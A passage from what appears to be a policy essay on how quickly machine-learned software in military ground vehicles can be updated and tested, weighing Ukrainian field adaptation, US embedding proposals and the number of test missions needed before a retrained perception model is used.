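The calculation is also unsuitable for the armed variant's gun, because reverting to an earlier version does not undo a wrongful engagement. Gallego (2026) asked the department how it balances rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy deliberately provokes such an engagement. For the example vehicle, a reasonable answer would be to allow emergency updates to the driving software but not to target selection. If the old target selection has become unsafe, the operator should approve every shot or the gun should stay locked until the tests are complete.

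### Which forces have shortened the cycle

Wood and Hamilton, citing Buchatskiy and Honcharuk's interview *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (2026), write that Ukrainian forces can adapt platforms, software, electronic warfare and doctrine in days. They add that the United States and other NATO countries generally cannot.

But many of the changes brigade workshops make are to radio frequencies and settings, which a crew can check with a short drive. A short drive reveals much less about a retrained perception model, which can fail only in one kind of light or at one kind of ditch. Public accounts do not show how many tests Ukrainian units run before they use a new model, or how often an update has made a vehicle worse. Ukraine can clearly make changes faster than before, but there is no comparable evidence that it can test them thoroughly any faster.

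American efforts are at an earlier stage. A Modern War Institute article proposes placing small teams of industry engineers and military experts in front-line units and training centres, so that field experience shapes designs in real time. A team at a training centre could also hang a newly reported disguise over a ditch within days and send the recordings to the testers. Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If suppliers write updates faster as a result, testing will probably account for more of the delay.

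Wood and Hamilton argue that cutting red tape cannot remove the basic difficulty of testing machine-learned systems quickly, and that reviews should run continuously alongside development. For the example vehicle, reviewers who already knew the old model and its evidence could start on the new one at once, but all 98 missions would still be needed. To complete them sooner, the buyer has to pay for more vehicles, crews and range space. Three vehicles each making four runs a day would finish the missions in nine days instead of 25.
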